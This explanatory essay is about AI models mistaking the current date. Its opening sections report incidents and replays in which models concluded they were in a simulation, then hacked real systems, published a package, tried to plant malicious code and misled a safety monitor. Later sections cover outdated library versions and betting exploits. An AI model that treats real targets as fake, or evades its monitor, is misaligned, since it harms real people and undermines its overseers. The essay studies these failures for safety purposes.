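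The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might. By the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. The evidence hadn't weakened, so the model's earlier decisions had probably influenced how it interpreted what came next.

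The researchers then replayed the moment at which the model was about to commit to the plan, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, much the same as before. It stopped using the original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

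If the model's argument about the date had caused its behaviour, evidence against the simulation should have changed that behaviour more than this. The date therefore looks at least partly like an excuse. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic's examples of the edits are signatures and certificate details. A replay that changed only the year would test the date's role more directly.

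Models repeatedly used the date to argue that their environment wasn't real. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%, citing a fake certificate chain and a simulated clock. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that 5%, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. In later tests, one model dismissed a stated date of 1 August 2026, arguing, "If this were real internet in reality (2025), the cert dates would be 2025". A deployed model that mistakes its training cutoff for the current date will nearly always find an unexpected date, which makes this a particularly convenient excuse.

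Anthropic also looked for a cause in training, and its findings give some support to the reinforcement-learning explanation for Gemini 3. Many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias a model toward assuming it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model correctly recognised that a website or application was fake and called reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour acceptable for that reason. But this became rarer as training went on, which suggests that the training didn't consistently reward it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

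The model's claim to be in a simulation also misled a monitor, a second language model that reads an agent's work and flags dangerous actions. When Anthropic gave it the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions if it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% if the researchers removed the reasoning.

### The model that stopped

In another of the July incidents, an internal research model reached the internet while searching for its assigned machine, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time testing whether that internet was real. It too explained away the date, speculating that it might be inside a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the real world. After concluding that it was in a replica, it scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company,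 judged that its target was real and out of bounds, and stopped the attack.

In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models respond better, but warned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison. Replays in September made the contrast with Mythos 5 look much weaker. When researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When they restarted it from the stage where it had tested the internet, it concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

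One of these experiments isolates the effect of the belief. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. It backed off in every replay when they wrote that the situation was real, and in none when they wrote that the internet was simulated. This model's conclusion about its surroundings therefore determined whether it stopped or carried on, even if it often reached that conclusion for bad reasons.

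However, knowing that a target is real doesn't always stop a model from attacking it. Claude Opus 4.7, the third model in the July disclosure, recognised that it had reached a real company but kept attacking because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays, a notice that access was forbidden sharply reduced its attacks, while further proof that the company was real made no difference.

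Mythos 5 behaved worse in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in one case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI found that the model often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated, but also that it carried on after AISI told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. A correct belief about the date would probably not have been enough to stop it in that case.

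### Would a model that always suspects a test behave well?

Some people who read about Gemini 3's suspicions thought they might be good news. They reasoned that a model that can never rule out a test will never risk misbehaving, so its developers should perhaps encourage the suspicion. They were assuming that the model expects a test designed to catch and penalise bad behaviour.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let q be the probability that a model assigns to being in a test, and s the share of tests that it expects to penalise bad behaviour. Let P be the penalty it expects from such a test and H the weight it gives to harming real people. The cost it expects from a harmful action is then

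(1 − q)H + qsP.

Stronger suspicion of being in a test makes a harmful action look worse only if sP, the penalty the model expects in a test, is greater than H, the weight it gives to harming real people. A model that cares nothing for real people has H = 0, so suspicion can only help restrain it. But if a model has H = 10 and P = 10 and expects only one test in ten to penalise bad behaviour, the action's expected downside falls from 9.1 to 1.9 as the model's suspicion rises from 10% to 90%. In a hacking exercise, s is close to zero because breaking into things earns the score. Suspicion can therefore remove a well-meaning model's main reason to hold back, even though it would restrain a malicious one.

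Gemini's behaviour fits this. Members of the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested it on three public sets of scenarios that tempt a model to act badly. In one scenario, a clinic has gaps in its patient records and must pass an upcoming audit. In another, the model is about to be deleted and could blackmail the employee responsible. A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged whether Gemini thought the situation was contrived and, if so, for what purpose.

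Gemini acted unethically almost as often when it clearly thought the situation was contrived as it did overall. But it behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it saw a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences. In one run, it reasoned that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". The team points out that this correlation doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. The replays of Anthropic's research model are better evidence of a cause, though in a different model.

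Anthropic found the same association when it rebuilt the hacking exercise as a fully simulated test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those runs its reasoning described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, again only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, and the test software was set up to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to ordinary use.

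Mythos 5's conduct in the July incident therefore weighs against permanent suspicion. It had identified the reason not to publish the package, but it set that reason aside because it concluded, partly from the year, that everything was staged. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, allow a model to say that it suspects a test but advise it "to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that followed this advice could be wrong about the date without becoming more willing to do harm.

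It is hard to tell from the published figures whether newer models do follow it. Anthropic examined the internal computations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether this made the choices better or worse.

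## What goes wrong when an agent knows the date but not what has changed?

An agent with the correct date in its system prompt can work out how old its knowledge is, but not which parts of it are now wrong. An agent that pays a firm's bills, for example, can only apply July's new tax rate if it notices that the old one may have changed, decides to look up the current one, and uses what it finds instead of what it remembers. If it succeeds nine times out of ten at each step it reaches, it gets the rate right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Making one step perfect only raises that to 81%.

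### Noticing that a fact may have changed

Facts go out of date at very different speeds. If facts of some kind change at random, once every T months on average, the probability that one of them has changed after a deployment gap of g months is

1 − e^(−g/T).

With a gap of eleven months, this gives a 17% chance of a change for a head of government who serves five years on average, and 99.6% for a software library with a new release every two months. The date line helps the agent work out the gap, g, but the agent has to judge the average time between changes, T, for itself.

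Some models don't recognise that a distant date is beyond their knowledge. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models from 2024 or earlier about facts that change over time, such as who leads a country or which club an athlete plays for. Some questions were about a date in 2050, so the right answer was "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time, Llama 3 70B 29% and Llama 3 8B 2%. A deployed agent faces a harder case than 2050, because it has to doubt things that were true eleven months ago, and nothing about them looks unusual.

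Much newer models still skip the check in some situations. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ran each task three times. The prompts asked for a feature without mentioning a library, so the agent had to choose the library and its version. Ten tasks involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a software project, where the programmer types the version of each component into a file. Each agent typed an outdated version from memory in all 30 of its runs on these tasks. For one common component, they wrote version 4 when the latest release was 7.0.1. The results don't show whether the agents failed to suspect a change or suspected one and didn't check.

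### Deciding whether to look again

The same decision comes up within a single task. An agent that checked a share price at ten o'clock has to decide at noon whether to check it again.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test of this called TicToc. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock trading to archived records. Each ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again, and each comes in three versions, with a short, medium or long wait before that question. At least five people judged each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference, of which 1,112 called for a new tool call and 1,904 for a direct answer. They scored a model by

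½ × (share of wanted calls it made + share of unwanted calls it avoided).

A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that never does.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, as expected, since the three versions of a conversation then look identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often whether or not people wanted them to, so the timestamps made them check more without making them much better at judging when to check. They also made more calls in longer conversations, possibly because they were responding to the number of messages rather than the hours elapsed.

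Stating the elapsed time outright helped little, so arithmetic doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning cited a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time also had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Further training on part of the data produced large gains in small open models, even on scenarios left out of the training.

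These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current agents. The test also measures agreement with people's judgement, and people can be wrong about how fast something changes.

### When the lookup itself is out of date

An agent can check for updates and still get an old answer. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, DeepSeek twice looked up Java libraries through a search service whose index was out of date. The service listed old releases as the newest, and DeepSeek used them.

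Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) created this problem deliberately in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*. They gave agents a web search tool that returned nothing later than a cut-off date, and asked them to fill in missing words in the abstracts of papers about scientific breakthroughs. The cut-off was three years before the paper's publication, the time of publication, or three years after it. The table shows how closely the completed abstracts matched the originals in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. It covers papers from 2015 with half the words in their abstracts missing.

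| Model | Search ends 3 years before | Search ends at publication | Search ends 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.833 | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.928 |

With the oldest search results, GPT-3.5-turbo scored no better than the abstract with its gaps unfilled (0.658). The search date hardly affected GPT-4o, although its score rose from 0.796 to 0.863 with later dates when three quarters of the words were missing. The pattern didn't hold for papers from 2003, on which GPT-3.5-turbo did best with the oldest results.

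Xian and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less affected by an outdated search tool. But GPT-4o's training data probably included information about these papers, and the agents were allowed to use their own knowledge when the search found nothing useful. That knowledge doesn't help with a fact that changed after the model's cutoff.

The agents also tended to reset the tool's date setting until the researchers added an instruction forbidding it. When they could choose among tools that each covered one year, they picked the latest year by default. This works for looking up a current tax rate but is often wrong for finding an old paper.

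### Choosing between memory and a document

An agent shouldn't always trust a document over its memory, because the document may be older. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking the model about the situation at the end of 2024 while showing it a paragraph about an earlier time, such as one about a former president. They also asked about a past date while showing a paragraph about the present. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

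| Model | Present, no text | Present, outdated text | Past, no text | Past, later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.7 | 38.8 | 55.5 | 26.6 |
| Phi-4 | 51.0 | 42.7 | 47.8 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 10.8 |

The models lost an average of 18% of their correct answers when given outdated text and 48% when given later text. The result for outdated text is more relevant to an agent that searches the web for a current fact and finds an old page.

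Genuine dates in a document help a model place it in time. When the researchers removed the dates from the later text, GPT-4o repeated the misleading answer 40% of the time, up from 15%. Passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search misled the models less than paragraphs written for the test, partly because the search often returned irrelevant text that the models could easily ignore.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and reject newer information. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". In other runs, Sharma and colleagues had a program block outdated versions and tell the agent which release to use instead. DeepSeek suspected that this message was a prompt injection in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in two runs with Java libraries. It doubted one genuine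 release because the number "doesn't sound real". It sometimes checked the official source and accepted the release, but in one run it insisted that a version 7 didn't exist.

This resembles Gemini 3's tendency to treat search results as fiction, and it fits the prompt-injection explanation for that tendency. No such suspicion appeared in Claude Opus 5.5's output. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to its harness, which labels the message as coming from a program the user installed and instructs the model to treat it as the user's own words. OpenCode returned the same text as an unexplained error. The two agents differed in both model and harness, so the comparison can't show which factor caused the difference.

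### A library version from before the advisory

Suppose that on 14 December 2026 a user asks a coding agent for a web page where customers can upload files. The agent's knowledge cutoff is January 2026, when the newest version of a certain upload library was 4.2. In August, the library's maintainers published a security advisory warning that every version up to 4.2 lets a visitor read other customers' files, and that version 4.3 fixes this.

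The agent writes "4.2" in the project's manifest, the file that lists the libraries to install. The library installs and the page works. The tests pass because they check only whether uploads arrive, not whether a stranger can read them. The correct date was in the prompt, but the agent sees no sign during the run that its choice is unsafe. Leaving out the version number would have avoided the problem, since the package installer normally fetches the newest release.

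Models tend to remember old library versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version beside each library they used. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff. This is probably because training data covers recent releases thinly, as it does recent months in general. For six of the models, the researchers had to rely on the cutoff the model gave when asked. Models usually give too early a date, so the true lag for those six may be longer.

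Some of these choices cause visible errors, because many old releases depend on a component that Python dropped in version 3.12. In a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers installed and passed an automatic code check under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under 3.12. An agent that runs its code would see the error and could try another version, but it would get no such warning from the upload library.

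### How often the remembered version is unsafe

In the same study, between 37% and 56% of the answers, depending on the model, included at least one library version with a known vulnerability. These figures overstate the role of the models' memory, because Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and, where a model gave no version, filled in the newest release as of February 2026. The most common vulnerable entry, Django 6.0.1, appears 400 times across all ten models. Nine of them have cutoffs before Django 6.0 came out, so the researchers almost certainly filled in those entries.

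The GPT-5.4 results allow a rough correction for vulnerabilities that would have occurred anyway. When the researchers asked the model for a separate list of libraries, it gave versions for only 6% of them, and 28% of its answers had a known vulnerability. When they asked for a version beside each library, it gave one 95% of the time, and the share of vulnerable answers rose to 46%. So remembered versions seem to have added about 18 percentage points to the share of vulnerable answers.

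Cases like the upload library, where the advisory comes after the cutoff, are the minority. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its cutoff, so the model could have learned about them in training. It chose the affected versions anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose cutoff was thirteen months before the researchers took their snapshot of the vulnerability records, had the largest share of vulnerabilities published after its cutoff, at 28%. Qwen3.5, whose cutoff was one month before the snapshot, had the smallest, at 9%. A longer deployment gap should increase this share, but it isn't the only factor, because five models with earlier cutoffs than Gemini's had smaller shares.

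The rate in real projects is much lower. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 changes to the library lists of popular projects on GitHub. When coding agents added or updated a library, they chose a version already known to be vulnerable in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available in 87% of the agents' cases. In 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the people's, the fix required upgrading to a new major version, which often breaks existing code.

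These are percentages of individual libraries, many of which have no recorded flaws, so they aren't comparable with the percentage of whole answers that Wang and colleagues report. Singla and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents and the people may have worked on different tasks, which could explain some of the gap between them.

### What a published cutoff gives an adversary

Developers publish their models' training cutoffs, and security databases date every advisory, so anyone can list the advisories issued after a model's cutoff. They can add changes in laws and prices. An agent that uses the model without search has no information about anything on this list. It takes almost no work to compile, applies to every copy of the model, and grows until the developer replaces the model.

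A supplier could use such a list against the agent that pays the firm's bills. If the government cut the tax in July, the supplier could keep charging the old rate, and the agent would judge the invoice to be correct.

An attacker targeting software may find it more useful to know which versions models prefer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 75% of the versions given for Requests, a widely used Python library for web traffic, were 2.31.0, and 73% of those for Django REST framework were 3.14.0. Both have known vulnerabilities, and at least nine of the ten models chose each of them. An attacker with a working exploit for one such version could look for websites that run it, without interacting with an agent or knowing which model wrote the code. Most of the relevant flaws were public before the cutoff anyway.

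A list of recent changes is much less useful to an adversary when the agent checks whether its facts are current. The adversary has to find an agent that has no search tool or doesn't look up the fact in question.

### How far looking things up repairs the error

In software, where researchers have measured this error, agents correct most of it when they look things up. Across all of Sharma and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected library, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Most of these outdated choices came from the GitHub Actions runs, in which neither agent looked anything up. Excluding those runs, the rates fall to 10% and 22%. Some of the remaining choices were deliberate, such as an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on Java 7, and an outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable.

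In the 44 Python runs, neither agent chose an outdated version. They mostly installed libraries with a command that fetches the newest release, and sometimes wrote a version range that allows it. Wang and colleagues found Python library versions lagging by many months, but their models had to write down a version without consulting anything. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the tools an agent uses matter more than what it remembers. The Java runs also suggest this. Opus consulted the official catalogue of Java libraries in 24 of 30 runs and chose an outdated version in six, while DeepSeek consulted it in 14 and chose an outdated version in 19.

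A compulsory check works even better. The blocking program compares every version with the official catalogue before the agent can save it. With this check, Opus ended up with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an outdated one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. The failures included two runs in which DeepSeek treated the program's message as unreliable and two in which Opus declared a library in a format the program couldn't read.

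Telling a model to avoid library versions with known vulnerabilities helps far less than giving it a list of safe versions. When Wang and colleagues gave models only the instruction, the share of vulnerable answers fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for some models it rose. When they put the list in the prompt, the share dropped to between 11% and 28%. Some of the remaining vulnerable answers involved libraries that had no release free of known flaws, and some involved libraries that the models added on their own.

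An agent can check an official catalogue to find the newest release of a piece of software. A tax rate or a market price may have no such catalogue, or several that disagree, so the agent has to find a page, work out how old it is and decide whether to believe it. The repair rates for software are therefore probably higher than an agent would achieve with most other facts.

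## When does a wrong date let someone else profit?

The philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then he gets up and sets off down the hall. He moves because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. His belief that it starts at noon can't explain why he got up, because he had held it all along.

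No description of the time can replace "now" in that explanation. The professor's belief that the meeting starts at noon explains why he left only if he also believed that it was noon. Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in a guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

Philosophers still use the terms that Lewis (1979) supplied in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. De dicto beliefs concern only what the world is like, while de se beliefs also concern the believer's own position in it, including in time. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, illustrates the difference with Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a Stanford library. In Briggs's version, Lingens finds an oracle's book that gives the aisle and floor where Lingens is lost, and the date.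 He can believe every word and still not find his way out, because he doesn't know that he is Lingens or that today is that date.

Similarly, a language model that hasn't been told the date may know hundreds of thousands of correct dated facts, which narrow down the date but don't determine it.

Updating by Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditionalization, doesn't solve this problem either. It sets the new probability of a claim A after evidence E to

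P(A and E) / P(E).

If someone is certain that it is noon and then sees a clock showing 12:01, the formula for updating their beliefs divides by zero, because they had given that observation a probability of zero. Keeping track of time therefore requires another rule for advancing one's belief about the current time. People do this without noticing, but a model is idle while it waits for a tool and has to infer from its input how much time has passed.

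### Selling to someone who has seen the news

Decision theorists usually study mistaken beliefs through bets, because bets translate beliefs into prices. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and an agent's credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a claim pays $100 if an event happens. An agent that has a credence of 0.3 in the event and cares only about its average gain should sell the claim at any price above $30.

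Suppose an agent that trades for its owner believes it is February 2026 and gives two companies a 30% chance of merging by the end of June. A buyer offers $35 for a claim that pays $100 if they do, and the agent sells, expecting to gain $5 on average. It is actually December 2026, and the companies merged in May, so the buyer collects $100 and makes a $65 profit.

The agent's credences were coherent, and its price was reasonable for someone in February. It lost because the buyer knew more.

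Telling the agent the correct date would not by itself change its 30% estimate, since the agent would still have no news about the merger. But it would change how the agent should interpret the offer. In February nobody knows the outcome, so an offer of $35 only shows that the buyer is more optimistic than the agent. By December anyone can look up the outcome, and a buyer who has done so will offer $35 only if the merger happened.

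Let k be the probability that the buyer knows the outcome, and assume that a buyer who doesn't know it would make the offer anyway. After receiving the offer, the agent should put the probability of the merger at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − k)).

This gives 30% if k is 0%, 46% if k is 50% and 81% if k is 90%. The sale stops being worthwhile once k exceeds about 20%. An agent that thinks it is February sets k close to zero, so its mistake about the date removes its reason to distrust the buyer.

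Financial markets have a much faster version of the same problem. On most exchanges, trading firms post standing offers to buy or sell at set prices. When news changes what a share is worth, those offers are stale until the firms cancel them, and other traders rush to "pick them off" first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this happens even when everyone receives the news at the same moment. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so a firm's cancellation has to arrive before every order to trade at the old price.

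Firms that expect to lose money this way can protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and process them together in a single-price auction, so that a tiny speed advantage would matter much less.

An agent with the wrong date can leave a price out of date for months, so a buyer doesn't have to act quickly to exploit it. The buyer can profit only if the agent has authority to trade and the value of what it trades has changed since the date the agent believes it is. In most cases where an agent has the wrong date, neither condition holds.

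### Losing the same amount whatever the date

An agent can also lose money to someone who doesn't know the date. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it is now after 2025. Under one wording of the offer, the agent thinks this is 90% likely and buys the ticket for $0.90. Under another wording, it thinks the same claim is 40% likely and sells the ticket back for $0.40. The other side has the ticket again and has gained $0.50, whatever the date is.

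This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together lose it money whatever happens. A single ticket is enough if the agent will buy it under one wording for more than it will sell it for under another. The other side keeps the difference and can repeat the trade until the agent runs out of money or notices. To find a suitable pair of wordings, the other side only has to ask the agent for prices.

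The traditional argument for coherent credences is that incoherent ones expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. An agent that gives a claim a credence of 0.65 under every wording can't be exploited this way, but it can still lose money to a buyer who knows the date, because 0.65 may be badly wrong. An agent with the correct date in its prompt can still quote two prices for the same bet if one wording leads it to use that date and another leads it to rely on habits from training.

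It is unknown whether real agents do this. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that many models give one year when asked what year it is, but change verb tense at a different year. This makes such pairs of wordings plausible, but they didn't ask the models to buy or sell anything.

### A prisoner without a clock

Some cases are harder to classify because the agent's prices change over time and it can foresee the change. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla, 2016) defines a diachronic Dutch book as a series of acceptable bets, offered at several times, that inflict a sure loss. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used one to defend a principle called Reflection, which roughly requires an agent's present credence in a claim to equal the credence it expects to have later. If an agent values a ticket at 50 cents now and knows it will value the ticket at 33 cents tonight, someone can sell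 the agent the ticket for 50 cents now and buy it back for 33 cents tonight.

Reflection has exceptions. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, discusses a person who may become sure after ten drinks that they can drive safely. Nobody should adopt that belief now just because they expect to hold it later, since the later belief is a bad one.

Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) describes a prisoner whose credence shifts predictably even though he reasons well throughout. A fair coin has decided his fate. A guard will switch off the light in his cell at midnight if the coin landed heads and leave it on if the coin landed tails. It is six in the evening, and the prisoner has no clock.

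At half past eleven the light is certain to be on, whichever way the coin fell. If the prisoner knew the time, this would tell him nothing. But he has only his own sense of time, and he can't rule out that midnight has passed. If it has, the light is evidence for tails. Let q be the probability he would give to its being past midnight if he ignored the light. His credence in heads should then be

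(1 − q) / (2 − q).

If q is 1/2, this is 1/3. At six o'clock the prisoner's credence in heads is 1/2, and he can predict that it will be lower at half past eleven. This violates Reflection, although he will have forgotten nothing and made no error.

Suppose a bookmaker with a watch visits the cell at six and sells the prisoner a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. At half past eleven, the bookmaker buys it back for 33 cents. The prisoner has lost 17 cents, regardless of how the coin landed.

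The bookmaker makes no profit on average without his watch. Suppose he also has to guess the time, and half of his return visits fall after midnight. In a quarter of cases, he arrives after midnight and the coin has landed heads. The light is then off, and the prisoner keeps a ticket that he knows is worth $1, gaining 50 cents. In the other three quarters, the light is on and the prisoner sells at a loss of almost 17 cents. His gains and losses average out to zero.

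A watch doesn't help the bookmaker either if the prisoner knows the schedule. When the bookmaker walks in, the prisoner learns that it is half past eleven, his credence in heads returns to 1/2, and he won't sell for less than 50 cents. To profit, the bookmaker has to know the time and keep his visit from revealing it.

The prisoner's loss is therefore like the loss on the merger claim, because someone who knows the time takes advantage of his ignorance of it. Briggs gives a general rule that a set of bets counts as a Dutch book only if the agent would accept them while fully informed about how the bookmaker chooses them. For example, a bookmaker might sell tickets on rain only when tomorrow will be dry, and tickets on dry weather only when it will rain. If each ticket costs $5 and pays $10 if it wins, someone who thinks rain is 50% likely would buy either one and would always lose. That loss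 results from ignorance of the bookmaker's method and doesn't show that a credence of 50% is incoherent.

Briggs adds that the right test is whether the bookmaker's behaviour matches the agent's expectations, not what the bookmaker knows, since a bookmaker can mislead someone without meaning to.

In a reply to Arntzenius, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, examined how his cases bear on Reflection. Their analysis turns on whether the later moment is a "stopping time", meaning one that the agent can recognise when it arrives. For the prisoner, half past eleven isn't. The moment when his own sense of time makes midnight an even bet is one, if that sense is reliable. At that moment, there is a three-quarters chance that the light is on and his credence in heads is 1/3, and a one-quarter chance that it is off and his credence is 1. The average is

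3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2,

the same as his credence at six. So Reflection holds for moments the prisoner can recognise, and the predictable shift appears only for a time picked out by somebody else's clock.

Other violations reveal a fault, but not incoherence. *Distorted Reflection* examines apparent counterexamples to the principle, and Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that expose incoherence from those that expose what Briggs calls self-doubt. An agent that expects to lose the date line from its context during a long task has good reason for self-doubt. It can foresee that its later prices will be worse, and anyone else who foresees this can plan trades around it.

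### When the bookmaker knows no more than the agent

The objection to the prisoner example was that the bookmaker had a watch. Christopher Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) presents a case where that objection isn't available. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Whenever she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is.

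Philosophers disagree about what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. "Halfers", including Lewis, say 1/2, because she has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders", including Adam Elga, who introduced the problem to philosophers, say 1/3, because only one of her three possible wakings follows heads.

A bookmaker who approaches Beauty only on Monday would have the same problem as one who visits the prisoner at a known hour. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, notes that such a bet exploits information Beauty lacks, and that the offer itself may reveal the day. Hitchcock's bookmaker avoids this by sleeping and waking when Beauty does, with the same memory loss. He offers her one bet on Sunday and another at every waking. The amounts below are Briggs's, without the few cents added to make each bet attractive.

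| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Bet at each waking | +$10 | −$10 |
| Number of wakings | 1 | 2 |
| Beauty's total | −$5 | −$5 |

To a halfer, each bet looks fair. Together they lose $5 however the coin falls, and the bookmaker never knows what day it is.

This seems to show that halfers are incoherent, but whether a halfer accepts the bets depends on how she makes decisions. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for. If Beauty wakes twice, she will reason in the same way both times, so accepting now is evidence that she accepts on the other day too. An evidential halfer therefore values the waking bet at

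½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5

and refuses it. A causal halfer reasons that she can't affect the other day's choice, and accepts.

In the 2010 chapter *Putting a Value on Beauty*, Briggs shows that the reverse combination can also be exploited. An evidential thirder counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and again in the stakes, and a different pair of bets costs her $5 for certain. Causal thirders and evidential halfers avoid a sure loss under Briggs's assumptions, mainly that Beauty bets the same way at wakings she can't tell apart. Both place the same bets, at odds that weight each outcome by its number of wakings.

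Copies of a language model that receive the same prompt are in much the same situation, apart from any randomness in how they pick tokens. Suppose a developer will withdraw a model after one year or after two, with equal probability, and use is steady. In a conversation without a stated date, someone offers the model a ticket that pays $1 if it is now in its second year of service. A halfer values the ticket at 25 cents, because the longer life has a probability of one half and half of its conversations fall in the second year. A thirder gives twice as much weight to the longer life because it contains twice as many conversations, and values the ticket at 33 cents.

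If the model pays a price p in every conversation, its operator's average total, per year's worth of conversations, is

½(1 − 2p) + ½(−p) = ½ − 1.5p.

This is zero at 33 cents, so an operator who adds up the results of all conversations should want the model to bet like a thirder, whatever the model's credence is.

The dispute about the credence is still open. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, uses a variant of the problem to argue that evidential decision theorists are exploitable whether they are halfers or thirders. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer's vulnerability to such bets doesn't show that she is irrational. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that a Beauty who dreams should have a credence of 1/2 in heads during the dream and a lower one once the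 researchers wake her.

The two sides differ by eight cents for the model in its first or second year. A model that assumes the current date is its training cutoff would value the ticket at nothing and sell it for a few cents, which is a much larger error on either view.

### Refusing, widening and paying to know

An agent can refuse to bet against people who know more than it does. But nearly any person or program with a calendar has the correct date, and an agent that pays bills or books flights can't refuse to deal with all of them. It can instead refuse trades whose value depends on something that may already have happened, and treat an unusually attractive offer of that kind as a warning.

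The agent can also widen its uncertainty, either by spreading its credence over many possible dates or by no longer using exact numbers. Briggs reports Brian Weatherson's suggestion that an agent unsure of its position in space and time may have no basis for any precise credence about it. Such an agent might buy the merger claim only below $25, sell it only above $60 and do nothing in between, so it would have turned down the offer of $35. If it kept to the same limits under every wording, it would also be safe from the ticket trick, because its highest buying price would always be below its lowest selling price. Like the trading firms that widen their prices, it would also turn down some good trades.

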